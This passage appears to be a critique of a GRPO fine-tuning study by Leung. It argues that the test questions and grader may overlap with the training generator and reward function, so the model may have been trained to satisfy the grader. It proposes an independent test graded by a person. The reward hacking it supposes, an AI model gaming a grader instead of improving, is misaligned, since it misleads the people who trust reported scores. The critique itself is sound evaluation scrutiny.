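Finally, the test questions may closely resemble the ones used in GRPO training. Leung says the test was held out, but doesn't say whether its typos, wordings and unknown tags came from the same generator as the training data. The scoring program may also share rules with the reward function, in which case GRPO trained the model to satisfy the test's grader. Leung lists measuring such reward hacking among the next steps. A second test with typos from real users, unknown tags from another source and grades checked by a person would show how much of the improvement remains.
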